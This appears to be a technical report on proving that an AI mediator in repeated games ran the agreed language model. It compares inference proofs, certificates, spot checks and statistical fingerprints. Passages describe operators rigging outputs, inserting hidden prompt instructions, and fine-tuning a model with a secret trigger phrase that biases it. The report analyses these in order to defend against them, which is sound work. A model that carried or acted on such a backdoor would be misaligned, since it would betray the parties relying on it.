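The factor of 17 is low partly because, as Solberg explains, his software generates text unusually slowly for that model. It takes 201 milliseconds per token, five times as long as for the similar model that uses all its parameters. FlashProve's factor rises at heavy load because ordinary serving becomes more efficient when the cards are busy, while the proving time stays the same. Total proving time on stated hardware is therefore more useful than the factor for comparing systems fairly.

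Proving linear programs has a similar overhead, about 40 times in Angel and colleagues' tests of Otti. So the hybrid saves time mainly because it proves a much smaller computation, not because proof systems handle equilibrium solvers unusually well. Solving Otti's test programs took about 10 to 100 milliseconds (own calculation from the proving times), while Solberg's software took 1.86 seconds to process a prompt of about 4,000 tokens and write 16 more.

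The earlier estimate for the game with 30 speeds was one to ten seconds on an ordinary processor. A FlashProve proof of a single window takes at least six times as long on a much more powerful chip. The hybrid's advantage is even larger in a small game such as Yield/Dare, where the certificate needs only a few hundred arithmetic constraints but the language model still has to process the whole prompt.

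Full-inference proofs are getting faster. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen on how his group and others have narrowed the gap between proving and inference over two years. It describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. But even if proving took no longer than running the model, a proof of 4,096 tokens would take almost two seconds on Solberg's hardware. A checker written for the game with 30 speeds could probably match that time today on a single processor core.

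## Which design keeps up with a repeated game?

The hybrid can keep up with a game that agents play once a second. A full-inference proof for a large model arrives a minute or more after the recommendation, so it suits slower games in which the agents can act first and check later.

The delay that matters is the proof lag, which is the time between a recommendation and the moment an agent finishes checking its proof.

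### Before acting, after acting or on challenge

Agents can ask for a proof at three different times.

| Timing | What the agents do | Best for |
|---|---|---|
| Before anyone acts | Ignore any recommendation without a valid proof | Actions that nobody can undo |
| A few rounds later | Obey now, and leave the mediator if a proof fails | Many rounds with low stakes |
| Only on challenge | Obey now, and demand a proof at random or when suspicious | Many rounds with expensive proofs |

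In the network example, each company normally loses one round's payoff in a collision. If a collision could permanently destroy data, they should wait for the proof before sending anything. They should also wait before making an irreversible payment, publishing confidential information or deleting records. Sometimes they can make an action reversible instead, for example by having a third party hold a payment until the proof arrives.

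Waiting for the proof limits how quickly rounds can follow each other. If every action is irreversible, a mediator with full-inference proofs can't run rounds much shorter than 76 seconds, even with FlashProve.

A proof on challenge works only if the operator signs each recommendation and commits to the inputs behind it when sending it. Otherwise the operator could invent a history that fits the recommendation after being challenged. The agents also need a rule about who pays for the proofs. A Sable proof costs about 6 cents, so a spiteful agent that challenged every round could run up a large bill for an honest operator.

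### How long can the agents wait?

A late proof protects the agents only if it deters the operator from cheating. Suppose the operator gains g in every round in which it cheats. After L rounds, an agent finds that a proof is invalid or missing, and the agents leave. From then on, the operator loses ℓ per round compared with staying honest. It values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. Cheating is then worth

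g(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) − ℓ(δ^L + δ^(L+1) + …) = [g(1 − δ^L) − ℓδ^L] / (1 − δ)

This is zero or less, so cheating doesn't pay, when

δ^L ≥ g/(g + ℓ)

If g and ℓ are equal and δ is 0.99, the right side is 1/2 and L can be at most 68. The next table applies this limit to the proof lags from the earlier sections (own calculations).

| Proof | Proof lag | Rounds of cheating, one-second rounds | Rounds of cheating, ten-second rounds |
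|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, Yield/Dare | Under 1 s | 1 | 1 |
| Hybrid, 30 speeds | Up to about 20 s | 20 | 2 |
| FlashProve, one window | 76 to 80 s | Up to 80 | 8 |
| Sable, 4,096 tokens | 111 s | 112 | 12 |
| Sable, 16,384 tokens | 438 s | 438 | 44 |

With one-second rounds, only the hybrid stays within 68 rounds. Sable's 92.5 seconds of proving would be too long even if verification took no time. With ten-second rounds, every proof in the table arrives in time.

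The operator's gain from cheating rarely equals its loss if caught. In Yield/Dare, the rigged coin gives the client 0.875 extra points per round, so the client could pay the operator up to that much to cheat. If the players catch the operator, it loses its fees. Two players who follow an honest mediator together get 1.17 points more per round than in the symmetric equilibrium without one, so they won't pay more than that in fees. With a lag of 12 rounds, deterring the operator requires a loss of at least 0.11 points per round, which a small fee covers. With a lag of 112 rounds, it requires a loss of 1.82, which is more than the players would pay, so the operator would also need to put up a deposit of about 66 points that it forfeits if a proof fails (own calculations).

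Player 2's threat to leave is credible in this game because he averages 4.67 without any mediator and only 3.625 with the rigged coin.

The operator might also cheat only once, in a round with unusually high stakes. If getting caught would lose it 1 point in every later round, that future business is worth 100 points at δ = 0.99. Cheating once is then profitable if it gains more than 99 points with a lag of one round, 89 with a lag of 12, or 32 with a lag of 112 (own calculation). In rounds with stakes above the threshold for their lag, the agents should wait for the proof even if they could undo their actions.

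The threat also fails near the end of a game. If everyone knows which round is the last, the operator can cheat in the final L rounds without losing future business. A deposit solves this too, as long as the agents hold it until they have checked the last proof.

### Rounds or seconds?

So far, δ has applied to each round, which makes sense if δ = 0.99 means the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round. Two agents working through a job of about a hundred rounds finish sooner if they play faster. At one round per second, they would probably finish before the first Sable proof had been checked.

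An operator might instead discount by the clock. For example, its customers might be equally likely to leave tomorrow however many rounds they play today. If the discount rate is r per second and the proof lag is T seconds, the condition becomes

e^(−rT) ≥ g/(g + ℓ)

The length of a round no longer matters. With equal gains and losses and a discount of 1% every ten seconds, the lag can be up to 690 seconds, so both FlashProve and Sable are fast enough even for one-second rounds. With a discount of 1% every second, the limit is 69 seconds, so both are too slow even for ten-second rounds (own calculations).

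An operator that expects to stay in business for years hardly discounts a two-minute delay, so a late proof can still deter it. But if it cheats anyway, the agents lose more when rounds are short. With the rigged coin, Player 2 would lose about 182 points in 112 rounds, compared with about 20 in 12 rounds (own calculation).

### What game theory adds about delay

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) shows how players can cooperate when they learn late what the others did. If the news always arrives within K rounds, they can split the game into K + 1 threads. With K = 2, the first thread is rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second starts at round 2, and the third at round 3. Players respond only to what happened earlier in the same thread, and that news has always arrived by the thread's next round.

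Each thread is then an ordinary repeated game without delay, with discount factor δ^(K+1). In a game without delay, a cheater gains g once before the punishment starts, so cheating brings no net gain if the discount factor is at least g/(g + ℓ). If L = K + 1, this gives the same condition as before. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that a limited delay does not prevent cooperation among players who are patient enough. They assume each piece of news includes the number of the round it refers to, as the mediator's signed messages do.

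Agents with different hardware will check proofs at different speeds. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) covers this case by modeling fixed delays that differ between pairs of players. Players who are patient enough can still cooperate, although for some discount factors the delay reduces the number of equilibria.

Some proofs may never arrive. Fudenberg and colleagues extend their result to news that occasionally gets lost, but a mediator has an easier remedy because the operator can resend the proof. The agents should set a deadline and treat a proof still missing after a reminder as failed. Even an honest operator may sometimes be unable to produce a proof, and Song aims for at most one such failure in about a million replies.

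Reporting information faster can harm cooperation. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) compared a lower interest rate, shorter periods between actions and a shorter delay in reporting information. If players observe each other perfectly, all three changes have the same effect. If their information is noisy and the interest rate is low, lowering the rate helps cooperation, but shortening the periods or the reporting delay harms it.

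It can help to wait for several alarms before leaving. Suppose a statistical test raises an alarm in 50% of the rounds in which the operator cheats and in 1% of honest rounds. Agents who leave at the first alarm would abandon an honest operator after about 100 rounds on average. If they instead judge the operator on blocks of ten rounds and leave only when a block has three or more alarms, they would wrongly accuse an honest operator about once in 88,000 rounds and still catch an operator who cheats every round in 95% of blocks (own calculation).

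A cryptographic proof has almost none of this noise, so agents should want it as soon as possible. Some delay is useful for the statistical checks described below.

### What the operator can prove once

If the payoffs stay the same from round to round, the mediator can draw from the same correlated equilibrium each time. The players still have no reason to disobey, because disobeying in one round doesn't change the recommendations in later rounds. So the operator can solve the game and prove the certificate once, before the first round. Each round then needs only a new seed and a proof of the draw.

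For the game with 30 speeds, the operator could divide the possible seeds into 900 ranges, one for each pair of speeds, and commit to the list. Each round's proof would show that the seed falls in one of those ranges and that the player's speed belongs to that range. This should take a few thousand arithmetic constraints instead of 280,000, and a few hundredths of a second to prove (own estimate).

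A language-model mediator can take the same shortcut. The model writes down a distribution once, the operator proves that answer, and ordinary code draws from it. If the game never changes, the slow proof is needed only once and takes a minute or two, so the hybrid loses almost all of its speed advantage.

The advantage returns if the payoffs change from round to round, because each new game needs a new proof. The hybrid operator can still prepare if it knows which games might come up. For example, if each company's data is either urgent or not, there are four possible games. The operator can prove all four certificates in advance and then show in each round that it used the right one. If the companies report their own urgency, the rule must also give them no reason to lie.

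Commitments to a language model can also last for many rounds, but some run out. Solberg points out that FlashProve's commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches. The earlier figure of around 16 million requests assumes 24 requests per batch. If each round lasts one second, a mediator that proves every round in its own batch would use up the commitment in about eight days (own calculation) and then have to make a new one.

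### When the mediator learns from play

Suppose the mediator doesn't know the payoffs and adjusts its distribution after seeing what happened in each round. Its recommendation in round 1,000 then depends on the previous 999 rounds. Proving all of them again in every round would soon take too long.

*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) describes a way to extend a proof instead. In the first round, the operator proves that it updated the agreed starting weights correctly. In the second, it proves that it updated the new weights correctly and that the first proof was valid. Each new proof covers the whole history, so the operator can discard the earlier ones. The proof stays short, and the time to extend it hardly grows with the number of rounds.

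A learning mediator also depends on outside records of the players' actions and their results. A single false record could change the recommendation even if the operator did every later calculation correctly. Goldwasser and Kalai solve this by having the source sign each record, so that the proof can include a check of the signature. In the network example, the link's equipment could sign a record of each round's traffic that includes the round number, so that the operator couldn't reuse an old record.

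If the source doesn't sign its records, the method works only for computations whose result would be false only if a substantial share of the records were wrong. The verifier then has to check some of the records itself and needs a secret key, so it can't simply pass the proof on to others. Signed records seem better for a mediator with several agents.

Goldwasser and Kalai give no timings, but researchers have built similar proofs for machine learning. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) presents Kaizen, which lets a developer prove a training run without fixing the number of steps in advance. A more recent method takes about 70 seconds to prove each training step of a text-generating network with 12 million parameters, and anyone can check the proof in 20 milliseconds.

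A mediator's update would be much smaller. In the game with 30 speeds, a simple learning algorithm keeps 60 weights, so one update might need a few thousand arithmetic constraints (own estimate). Checking the previous proof inside the new one would probably take most of the proving time. There seem to be no published timings for such a mediator.

Some rules don't need the history, so the operator can prove the result without work that grows with the number of steps, as in the training proofs by Tan and colleagues. For example, a mediator could choose the best equilibrium for the average payoffs recorded so far. The operator would then need to prove only the running averages and a new certificate.

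A language model usually learns from play by reading the record of earlier rounds, so its prompt keeps growing. If each round adds 100 tokens, the prompt reaches 16,384 tokens after about 160 rounds. With ten-second rounds, Sable's lag is then still within the limit of 68 rounds. After about 330 rounds, or 55 minutes of play, proving would take an estimated 19 minutes, or 114 rounds (own calculation). The operator could have the model summarise the record, or use a system that links proofs between replies. In Song's design, each proof refers to the state of the conversation before and after the reply.

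### Proving every round or only some

An operator must also produce proofs as fast as the game produces recommendations. If each proof takes 92.5 seconds and a new round starts every second, a single graphics card falls further behind every round. The operator would need 93 cards, at about $230 an hour. With ten-second rounds, it would need ten cards, at about $25 an hour (own calculations).

Batching reduces the compute this requires. With ten-second rounds, FlashProve could collect 24 rounds and prove them together in 221 seconds, while the next 24 are under way. A single H100 could therefore keep up, and the proof for the first round in each batch would arrive about 48 rounds later, which is within the limit (own calculation).

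The operator can save more by proving only some of the rounds. If the agents check each round with probability q, the condition for deterrence becomes

δ^L × q / [1 − δ(1 − q)] ≥ g/(g + ℓ)

With equal gains and losses and δ = 0.99, this gives the following limits (own calculations).

| Share of rounds checked | Longest lag that still deters cheating |
|---|---|
| All | 68 rounds |
| 1 in 10 | 60 rounds |
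| 1 in 20 | 51 rounds |
| 1 in 50 | 29 rounds |
| 1 in 100 | None |

Checking one round in 20 cuts the proving work by 95% and shortens the permitted lag by only a quarter. With ten-second rounds, one graphics card would have 200 seconds on average for each Sable proof. The agents must choose the rounds at random after the operator has signed its recommendations, because an operator that knew the choice in advance would cheat in the other rounds.

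*A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) divides the gain from each possible deviation by a measure of how well the checks detect it, then takes the largest result over all situations. A mediator's agents should likewise set the share of rounds they check, and any deposit, based on the cheat with the largest ratio rather than the average cheat.

### Lighter checks on the language model

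Agents who accept late or occasional checks may not need a full cryptographic proof. One alternative is hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a record of the program it ran, but agents must then trust the chip's maker. Other methods check samples or statistical traces of the model's computation.

#### Spot checks

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the operator runs the model normally and commits to its trace, which contains the values its artificial neurons produced. The client then picks one output neuron at random. The operator reveals that neuron's value, the values that fed into it and the committed weights that connect them, and the client recalculates the neuron's value. The client then picks one of the inputs and repeats the check, working back layer by layer to the prompt.

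For Llama-2-7B, the operator needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the trace, and the client needed 12.4 milliseconds to check one path. On the same machine, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the model's inference. The trace had 192 tables with 64 rows each, so a longer text would probably take longer. The spot check also sends more data than zkLLM, about 3.4 MB compared with 183 KB.

This speed suits proof on challenge well. The operator can commit to every round's trace and reveal a path only when an agent asks.

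However, the guarantee is much weaker. It mainly protects against an operator that runs a different model, because two models that behave differently also differ internally at many points. Anchuri and colleagues could tell Llama-2-7B from its chat version on every path they tested. They also tried to forge traces, including for an answer in which they swapped the most and least likely words, and none of the forgeries passed. But they leave protection against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem.

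If an operator can get the answer it wants by altering a single number in a layer 4,096 numbers wide, checking one random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of finding the change. To deter this, the agents would have to make the operator lose about 41 times as much per round as it gains. If they checked 100 paths every round, a loss equal to the gain would again be enough, with a lag of up to 35 rounds, but the operator might have to send 340 MB each time (own calculations).

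The revealed numbers could also help Player 1 work out Player 2's instruction, so only a trusted auditor could do the check before the round ends.

Anchuri and colleagues add a dispute protocol with two servers, at least one of which must be honest. If the servers disagree, the client repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until it finds the first wrong step. A trace the size of the one in their test has about 50 million numbers, so this would take about 26 halvings (own calculation). Arbitrum and other systems that speed up the Ethereum blockchain settle disputes in a similar way.

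#### Statistical fingerprints

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a short fingerprint of the model's internal numbers. A verifier with the same model processes the text again and compares the results. Each fingerprint covers 32 tokens and takes 258 bytes, so 4,096 tokens need about 33 KB, compared with 134.8 MiB for a Sable proof. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, without false alarms.

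Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found in *DiFR* that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models misses small changes such as lower precision. They also point out that such fingerprints show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A bribed operator could write "dare" itself, run the right model over the text and send a perfect fingerprint.

One of their methods, Token-DiFR, closes this gap by checking the choice of words. The provider and the verifier share a random seed, which determines the random number that the model adds to each possible token's score before picking the highest. The verifier reruns the model and measures how far the provider's token scored below the highest. More than 98% of tokens match exactly, and most of the rest are near ties caused by rounding. The method almost perfectly detected a model with 4-bit weights from 300 tokens and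 added no overhead for the provider. A second method, Activation-DiFR, needed only two tokens, but it relies on fingerprints and doesn't check the choice of words.

With Token-DiFR, an auditor who sees both messages could detect the rigged coin in about 15 rounds with at most a 5% chance of error either way, compared with roughly a hundred rounds for Player 2 on his own (own calculation). This assumes that the model draws the pair of actions correctly from the shared seed. The rigged coin then changes that pair in 3/8 of rounds, while rounding might change one of the two words in about 4% of honest rounds.

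But the auditor needs the model's weights, the full prompt and the seed. The agents would have to trust the auditor with their payoffs and instructions, and an operator with a closed model would have to trust it with the weights.

Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, keep the prompt private. The user encrypts it and hides inside it a few test tokens whose correct results are already known. The provider can't tell which tokens are tests, so it would get them wrong if it ran a different model. One version of the method is about 15 times faster than a zero-knowledge proof for Llama-2-7B. However, in the version with test tokens, a provider that skips one token of a 100-token prompt with three test tokens would still pass 97% of the time (own calculation from their formula).

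### Do lighter checks narrow the hybrid's advantage?

Occasional checks are enough if the agents mainly fear that the operator will save money by using a cheaper model. That kind of cheating affects most of the computation in many rounds, so the checks will find it. A language-model mediator could then run at nearly full speed, even with one-second rounds.

These checks help much less against an operator that takes bribes, because it can run the whole computation and change only the final word. Song's sampled proofs explicitly do not cover small changes of this kind. Lowering their error threshold from the default of one half to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much proving work. Token-DiFR is the best of these checks against a changed word, but it requires the trusted outsider that the proof was meant to replace.

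The hybrid can also use late and occasional checks. An auditor who knows the payoffs can check the certificate for a small game almost instantly and then recompute the draw from the seed, without a graphics card or a copy of the model. Unlike the statistical checks, this check is exact, so a single wrong recommendation is enough to expose the operator.

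## What does a proof of the model's inference leave unverified?

A full-inference proof shows that the operator ran the committed model on a certain input and passed on its output. The output could still be bad advice, the model could be biased and the input could be false. The proof establishes that y = F(W, x, r), where y is the answer, W the weights, x the input and r the seed, but the agents have to find out for themselves where the weights and the input came from.

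### The weights

The commitment stops the operator from switching models after it has seen a dispute, but the operator can still commit to a biased model. It could fine-tune a model on thousands of disputes that all end in its client's favour, publish the commitment and then produce a valid proof for every recommendation. It could also train the model to favour whoever uses a certain phrase, and tests that lacked the phrase would not reveal the bias.

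Agents are safer with an open-weight model. Solberg has the verifier take the commitment from a public registry, never from the server. Anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights. This rules out secret fine-tuning by the operator, but not bias from the model's developer. The registry also holds a fingerprint of the model's constants and lookup tables, because a server that supplied its own tables could alter the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

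A closed model can't be checked this way. A proof of training could in principle show which data produced the weights, but the training proofs described earlier cover a text-generating model with only 12 million parameters.

### The prompt

The operator also puts the prompt together. It could leave out Player 2's message, or add the sentence "If the case is close, favour Player 1". The proof would still be valid, because the model would have produced its answer from that prompt.

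In Sable, the client must receive the full prompt, including any instructions the server added. If the server proves a run with a hidden instruction at the start, the client's verifier rejects the proof because it covers a different prompt. This works when nothing in the prompt is private, but in many disputes the agents would not want each other to read their messages to the mediator.

Song allows hidden instructions but includes them in the commitment to the model, so the provider can't change them for a single request. The agents would know that the same instructions applied in every round, but those instructions could have included "favour Player 1" from the start. A mediator should instead publish its instructions, hide only the agents' messages and prove to each agent that its own message is in the prompt. Both systems give the verifier the whole request, so either would need to be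 extended to support this.

Even a complete prompt can contain false statements. Player 1 might exaggerate how urgent its data is, or a tool might return a wrong measurement of the link's capacity. Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from the guarantee. The hybrid has the same weakness, since its proof takes the committed payoffs as given.

### Cut-off answers and unwelcome seeds

By default, FlashProve checks only a single token and leaves the rest of the answer unverified. Solberg describes two further gaps. The first is that a shortened reply can pass as complete. Suppose the model writes "Player 1: dare if the backup has finished, otherwise yield". The operator could cut this to "Player 1: dare" and still have a valid proof. Sable closes this gap by also proving that the reply ended where the model stopped or at the announced maximum length.

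FlashProve also does not check random sampling. A model that always picks its most likely next token gives the same answer to the same prompt, so it can't draw "both yield" in only half the rounds. With FlashProve, ordinary code should therefore make the draw instead of the model.

Sable does check sampling, and it derives the seed from a number the client chooses. A player who knew the seed could rerun the model and read the other player's instruction, so a mediator would need the joint seed described earlier and a version of Sable that can hide it.

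A server can also refuse to answer. If the operator wants only Player 1 to dare, it could report a fault after any other draw and ask for a new seed. Each draw has a 1/4 chance of giving that outcome, so the operator would need four attempts on average (own calculation). Solberg suggests that clients count refusals, or reveal their number only under an arrangement that requires the server to answer. The hybrid needs the same protection because its draw also depends on a seed.

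### How close is the proved model to the original?

Sable's proof covers only the whole-number version of the model. Solberg compared the whole-number and original versions of Qwen2.5-32B and two Qwen3 models. The first column of figures below gives the share of positions in WikiText-2, a standard text, where both versions ranked the same next token first. The other columns give test scores for the original and then the whole-number version.

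| Model | Same first choice | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.3% | 83.2% → 81.8% | 88.6% → 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 81.8% → 80.4% | 93.9% → 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.7% | 79.6% → 78.0% | 92.7% → 91.4% |

Two common 8-bit versions of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original at 95.5% and 93.9% of positions, so Sable's version differs noticeably more from the original. The test scores fall much less than you might expect from the agreement figures, probably because a text can often continue in several equally good ways.

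Rounding errors matter most in close decisions. On MMLU, the scores of the best and second-best answers are closer for the Qwen3 models than for Qwen2.5, so rounding errors of about the same size change more of Qwen3's answers. A mediator's hard cases are also close decisions. If the original model gives a slightly higher score to letting Player 1 go first, the whole-number version might give the higher score to Player 2.

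Rounding can also change how a model behaves. The whole-number Qwen3-32B began 527 of 1,319 maths answers by thinking aloud, compared with 92 for the original, and Solberg attributes most of its lower maths score to this change. FlashProve has only agreement figures and no task benchmark results, so the effect of rounding on its answers is harder to judge.

Agents who want to know how a mediator behaves should therefore test the version that the operator will serve and prove. Anyone with the weights can reproduce that version's test results exactly, whereas an ordinary model's outputs can vary even with random sampling turned off, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out.

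### Which parts have machine-checked proofs?

An inference proof also depends on the proof system having no mistakes. Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and Constantin reports that the team used Lean to prove the main security guarantees because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Pogorelec explains that the Lean proofs cover only some parts of the system.

| Part | How its developers checked it |
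|---|---|
| FlashProve, protocol | Machine-checked proofs in Lean |
| FlashProve, slow reference verifier | Lean proof that it accepts only what the security theorem covers |
| FlashProve, fast C++ verifier | Tests, in which it always agreed with the reference verifier |
| FlashProve, prover | Tests and manual review |
| Sable, protocol | Written mathematical proofs |
| Sable, prover and verifier | Tests, including attempted forgeries |

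A correct verifier won't accept a false statement, even if the prover has a bug. But such a bug could leak hidden data, and a mediator has to keep both players' instructions secret. In a high-stakes dispute, the agents could run FlashProve's slow verifier as well as the fast one.

Solberg tested Sable by changing each message of a proof, one at a time, and the verifier rejected every altered proof. In another test, the verifier rejected a proof that contained a wrongly scaled row of numbers, but accepted the same proof once Solberg removed one limit from the system. A single missing check can therefore cause the verifier to accept a wrong calculation, which is a good reason to want machine-checked proofs for Sable as well.

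FlashProve-Next has 28 Lean modules. Song labels each claim in the paper with a status such as machine-checked, measured, assumed or open. One open question is whether FlashProve-Next's newest prover hides everything it should.

The hybrid needs a correct proof system too, even though its own checker is small.

### Can language models find an equilibrium?

The value of a full-inference proof depends on how well the model chooses recommendations. Recent experiments have mostly tested language models as players. No published experiment seems to give players private recommendations from a language model and measure what they would gain by disobeying. In the closest experiment, by Gemp and colleagues, players gained by following advice, but a solver chose the advice rather than a language model.

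*Do Language Models Mix?* used matching pennies, a game in which two players, Row and Column, each pick one side of a coin. Row wins if the sides match, and Column wins if they differ. In the unequal versions, one side is worth more. In equilibrium, Row should still pick that side half the time, but Column should pick it only 25% or 12.5% of the time, depending on the stakes.

Six models played both roles at both stakes, giving 24 results. When the models reasoned before answering, all 24 differed significantly from the equilibrium. For example, Qwen3.8 27B picked the valuable side 99.4% of the time as Row. As Column, it picked that side 2.3% of the time, compared with 25% at equilibrium. Rarely picking it is a good reply to a Row player who nearly always does.

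When the models could also use a randomising tool, none of Claude Haiku's four results differed significantly from the equilibrium, but 17 of the 24 results across all the models still did. Qwen3.8 picked the valuable side 64.8% of the time as Row at the lower stakes. So a tool that draws from given probabilities is not enough, because many models also choose the wrong probabilities.

A mediator with the same tendency would do badly in Yield/Dare, where the most likely pair in the correct distribution is "both yield". If the model recommended that pair in 99% of rounds and split the remaining rounds evenly between the other two collision-free pairs, a player told to yield would gain almost a full point on average by daring (own calculation). If both players worked this out, they would both dare and get nothing. The operator could still produce a valid inference proof in every round.

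Results in larger games look better, but they don't establish equilibrium play. In *GENSTRAT*, the strongest play roughly broke even against the exact equilibrium, which a player can do without using an equilibrium strategy. In ordinary matching pennies, someone who always picks heads breaks even against an opponent who mixes evenly, but loses every round to anyone who notices the pattern.

In the benchmark, twelve models also played more than 40,000 matches against each other in 50 computer-generated card games. The gap between the best and worst model was 3.3 chips per game over all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight hardest. Agents should therefore care more about which model the operator uses as their games get more complex. An inference proof does help here, because it shows agents that the operator ran the strong model they chose.

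*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tests whether copies of the same model can coordinate without a mediator. It covers 13 models and games with 2 to 10 actions, and scores the players' combined payoff. A score of 0 matches the worst symmetric equilibrium, and 1 is the best possible outcome.

That is a useful measure of coordination, but it would be a poor test of a mediator because it can favor advice that self-interested players would not follow. In Yield/Dare, always telling both players to yield would score 1 if they obeyed, but they would not. The best correlated equilibrium, which they would follow, would score only about 0.44 (own calculation). A better test would be to request many recommendations from the model, count how often it gives each pair, and check whether those frequencies satisfy the obedience constraints. With 1,000 requests, each frequency would be accurate to within about three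 percentage points (own calculation).

### Does an optimality certificate make the inference proof redundant?

If the language model writes down a distribution for Yield/Dare together with its multipliers, and a small checker accepts both, the agents know that the advice is obedient and has the largest possible total payoff. They would learn nothing more about the quality of these numbers from a proof that a particular model wrote them, and that proof would take at least a minute to produce and check.

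The operator doesn't need a language model to find the numbers either, since a conventional solver can do it. Nash equilibria are harder to find. According to *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025), finding one is PPAD-complete, so researchers don't expect a fast method for every game. If the rule required a Nash equilibrium of a large game, a model might find one where a conventional solver failed. A checker could still test the result directly, so the inference proof would add no evidence that the result is valid.

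The argument is weaker when several recommendations are valid, as in the format game. If the agents can agree on a tie-breaking rule, the inference proof is still redundant.

But the agents might prefer to let a model choose, for example by asking it to read the record of their past dealings and decide whose format they should use this time. A bribed operator could replace the model's answer, B, with A, and the certificate would still pass. A proof that covers the whole answer and the agreed record would expose the switch. If the agents only want an impartial choice, though, a coin toss with the joint seed is fairer and takes almost no computation to prove. The inference proof is worth the extra computation when the agents care about the reasons for the choice.

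They can also use a certificate to limit which distributions the model can choose. In Yield/Dare, they could require an obedient distribution with a total payoff of at least 10 and let the model choose among those. Each player would then average between 4.17 and 5.83 points per round, whichever distribution the model picked. Without the minimum, a biased model could leave one player with 2 points per round (own calculations). The checker needs only the obedience constraints and the total, so it doesn't need multipliers.

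The inference proof would then protect each player against a loss of at most 1.67 points per round, the width of that range. The agents can compare that amount with the price of the proof and what they would lose by waiting for it.

### The case for proving the whole run

The full proof is most useful when the agents want a judgement they can't write down as a rule. No certificate can cover such a judgement, but a proof of every token would at least show that the agreed model reached it from the prompt they approved.

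A proof protects users from outsiders as well as from the operator. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who tampers with a model's output on its way to the user. In the hybrid, the proof covers only the final action, so an attacker could still rewrite the explanation. A proof of the whole reply would protect both the action and the explanation.

The strongest reason to want the full proof is that it connects a model's test results to its later decisions. Constantin reports that Anthropic expects independent evaluators to use such proofs to confirm that the model they are testing is the one the provider serves. An evaluator could test a mediator for favouritism by running each of 1,000 disputes twice, with the two companies' names swapped the second time. If the second run always gave the same advice with the names swapped, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that names affect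 fewer than about 0.3% of similar disputes (own calculation).

Without a proof, the operator could pass this test with one model and then use another. With a full-inference proof for each recommendation, the agents would know that the tested model had produced theirs too. The test result would apply to their case only if the evaluator had used the same whole-number version of the model and the same instructions. Even then, it would not rule out a secret phrase that none of the 1,000 disputes contained.

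## Can agents trust the game that the language model wrote down?

Agents can trust the game only if they check it. The hybrid's proof shows that a recommendation follows from the committed game, but the proof is still valid if the language model wrote down the wrong game. This is the design's main gap, because a single wrong number can mean that an agent would do better by disobeying the advice.

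### One wrong payoff

Suppose Player 1 actually gets 8 for daring while Player 2 yields, but the model wrote 7. The operator solves the written game and proves the optimum from earlier, in which both players yield together half the time. When Player 1 is told to yield, obeying still gives her 14/3. But Player 2 will yield with probability 2/3, so daring gives her 2/3 × 8 = 16/3, and she disobeys.

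She then dares in every round, and the players collide whenever Player 2 is told to dare, which is a quarter of the time. Player 1 averages 6 points, compared with 5.5 if she obeyed, while Player 2's average falls from 5.25 to 1.5 (own calculations). If the model made the same mistake about both players, both would always dare and get nothing, even though the operator's proofs would pass in every round.

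A much smaller error would have the same effect. In the written game, a player told to yield gets the same payoff from obeying as from daring, so even a true payoff of 7.01 would make daring the better choice. Such ties are common in optimal equilibria because maximising the total payoff tends to push some obedience constraints to their limit. Errors in the other direction do less damage. If the true payoff were 6.5, both players would still obey, and the mediator would only miss a slightly better equilibrium.

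### Leaving a margin for error

The agents can choose a rule that tolerates mistakes. Suppose the mediator gives each of the three collision-free outcomes a probability of 1/3. A player told to yield then knows that the other player will yield half the time. Obeying is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and daring is worth half her payoff from daring when the other player yields. She obeys as long as that payoff is at most 8.

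In the written game, this distribution has a total payoff of 10 instead of 10.5, so each player loses a quarter of a point per round. Larger margins reduce the payoff further (own calculations).

| Safe if daring against a yielder pays at most | Both yield | Each dares alone | Total payoff in the written game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 10.5 |
| 7.5 | 2/5 | 3/10 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 10 |
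| 9 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 9.75 |

A margin can also cover every payoff at once. If each number might be wrong by up to 0.1, the difference between two of them might be wrong by up to 0.2, so the solver subtracts 0.2 from every difference in the obedience constraints. The constraints stay linear, and the same kind of certificate proves the optimum. In Yield/Dare, both players would yield with probability 3/7, and the total would be about 10.29 (own calculation).

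No reasonable margin would cover a model that swapped two payoffs or left out an action.

### How often do models get the game wrong?

In *Autoformalization of Game Descriptions using Large Language Models*, Mensfelt, Stathis and Trencsenyi (2024) tested GPT-4o on 110 descriptions of five classic two-player games. GPT-4o translated all the textbook versions correctly. For newly invented stories, such as two politicians competing in a campaign, it got 90% right when the text gave the payoffs as numbers and 83% when it gave them only in words. Most errors were wrong payoffs.

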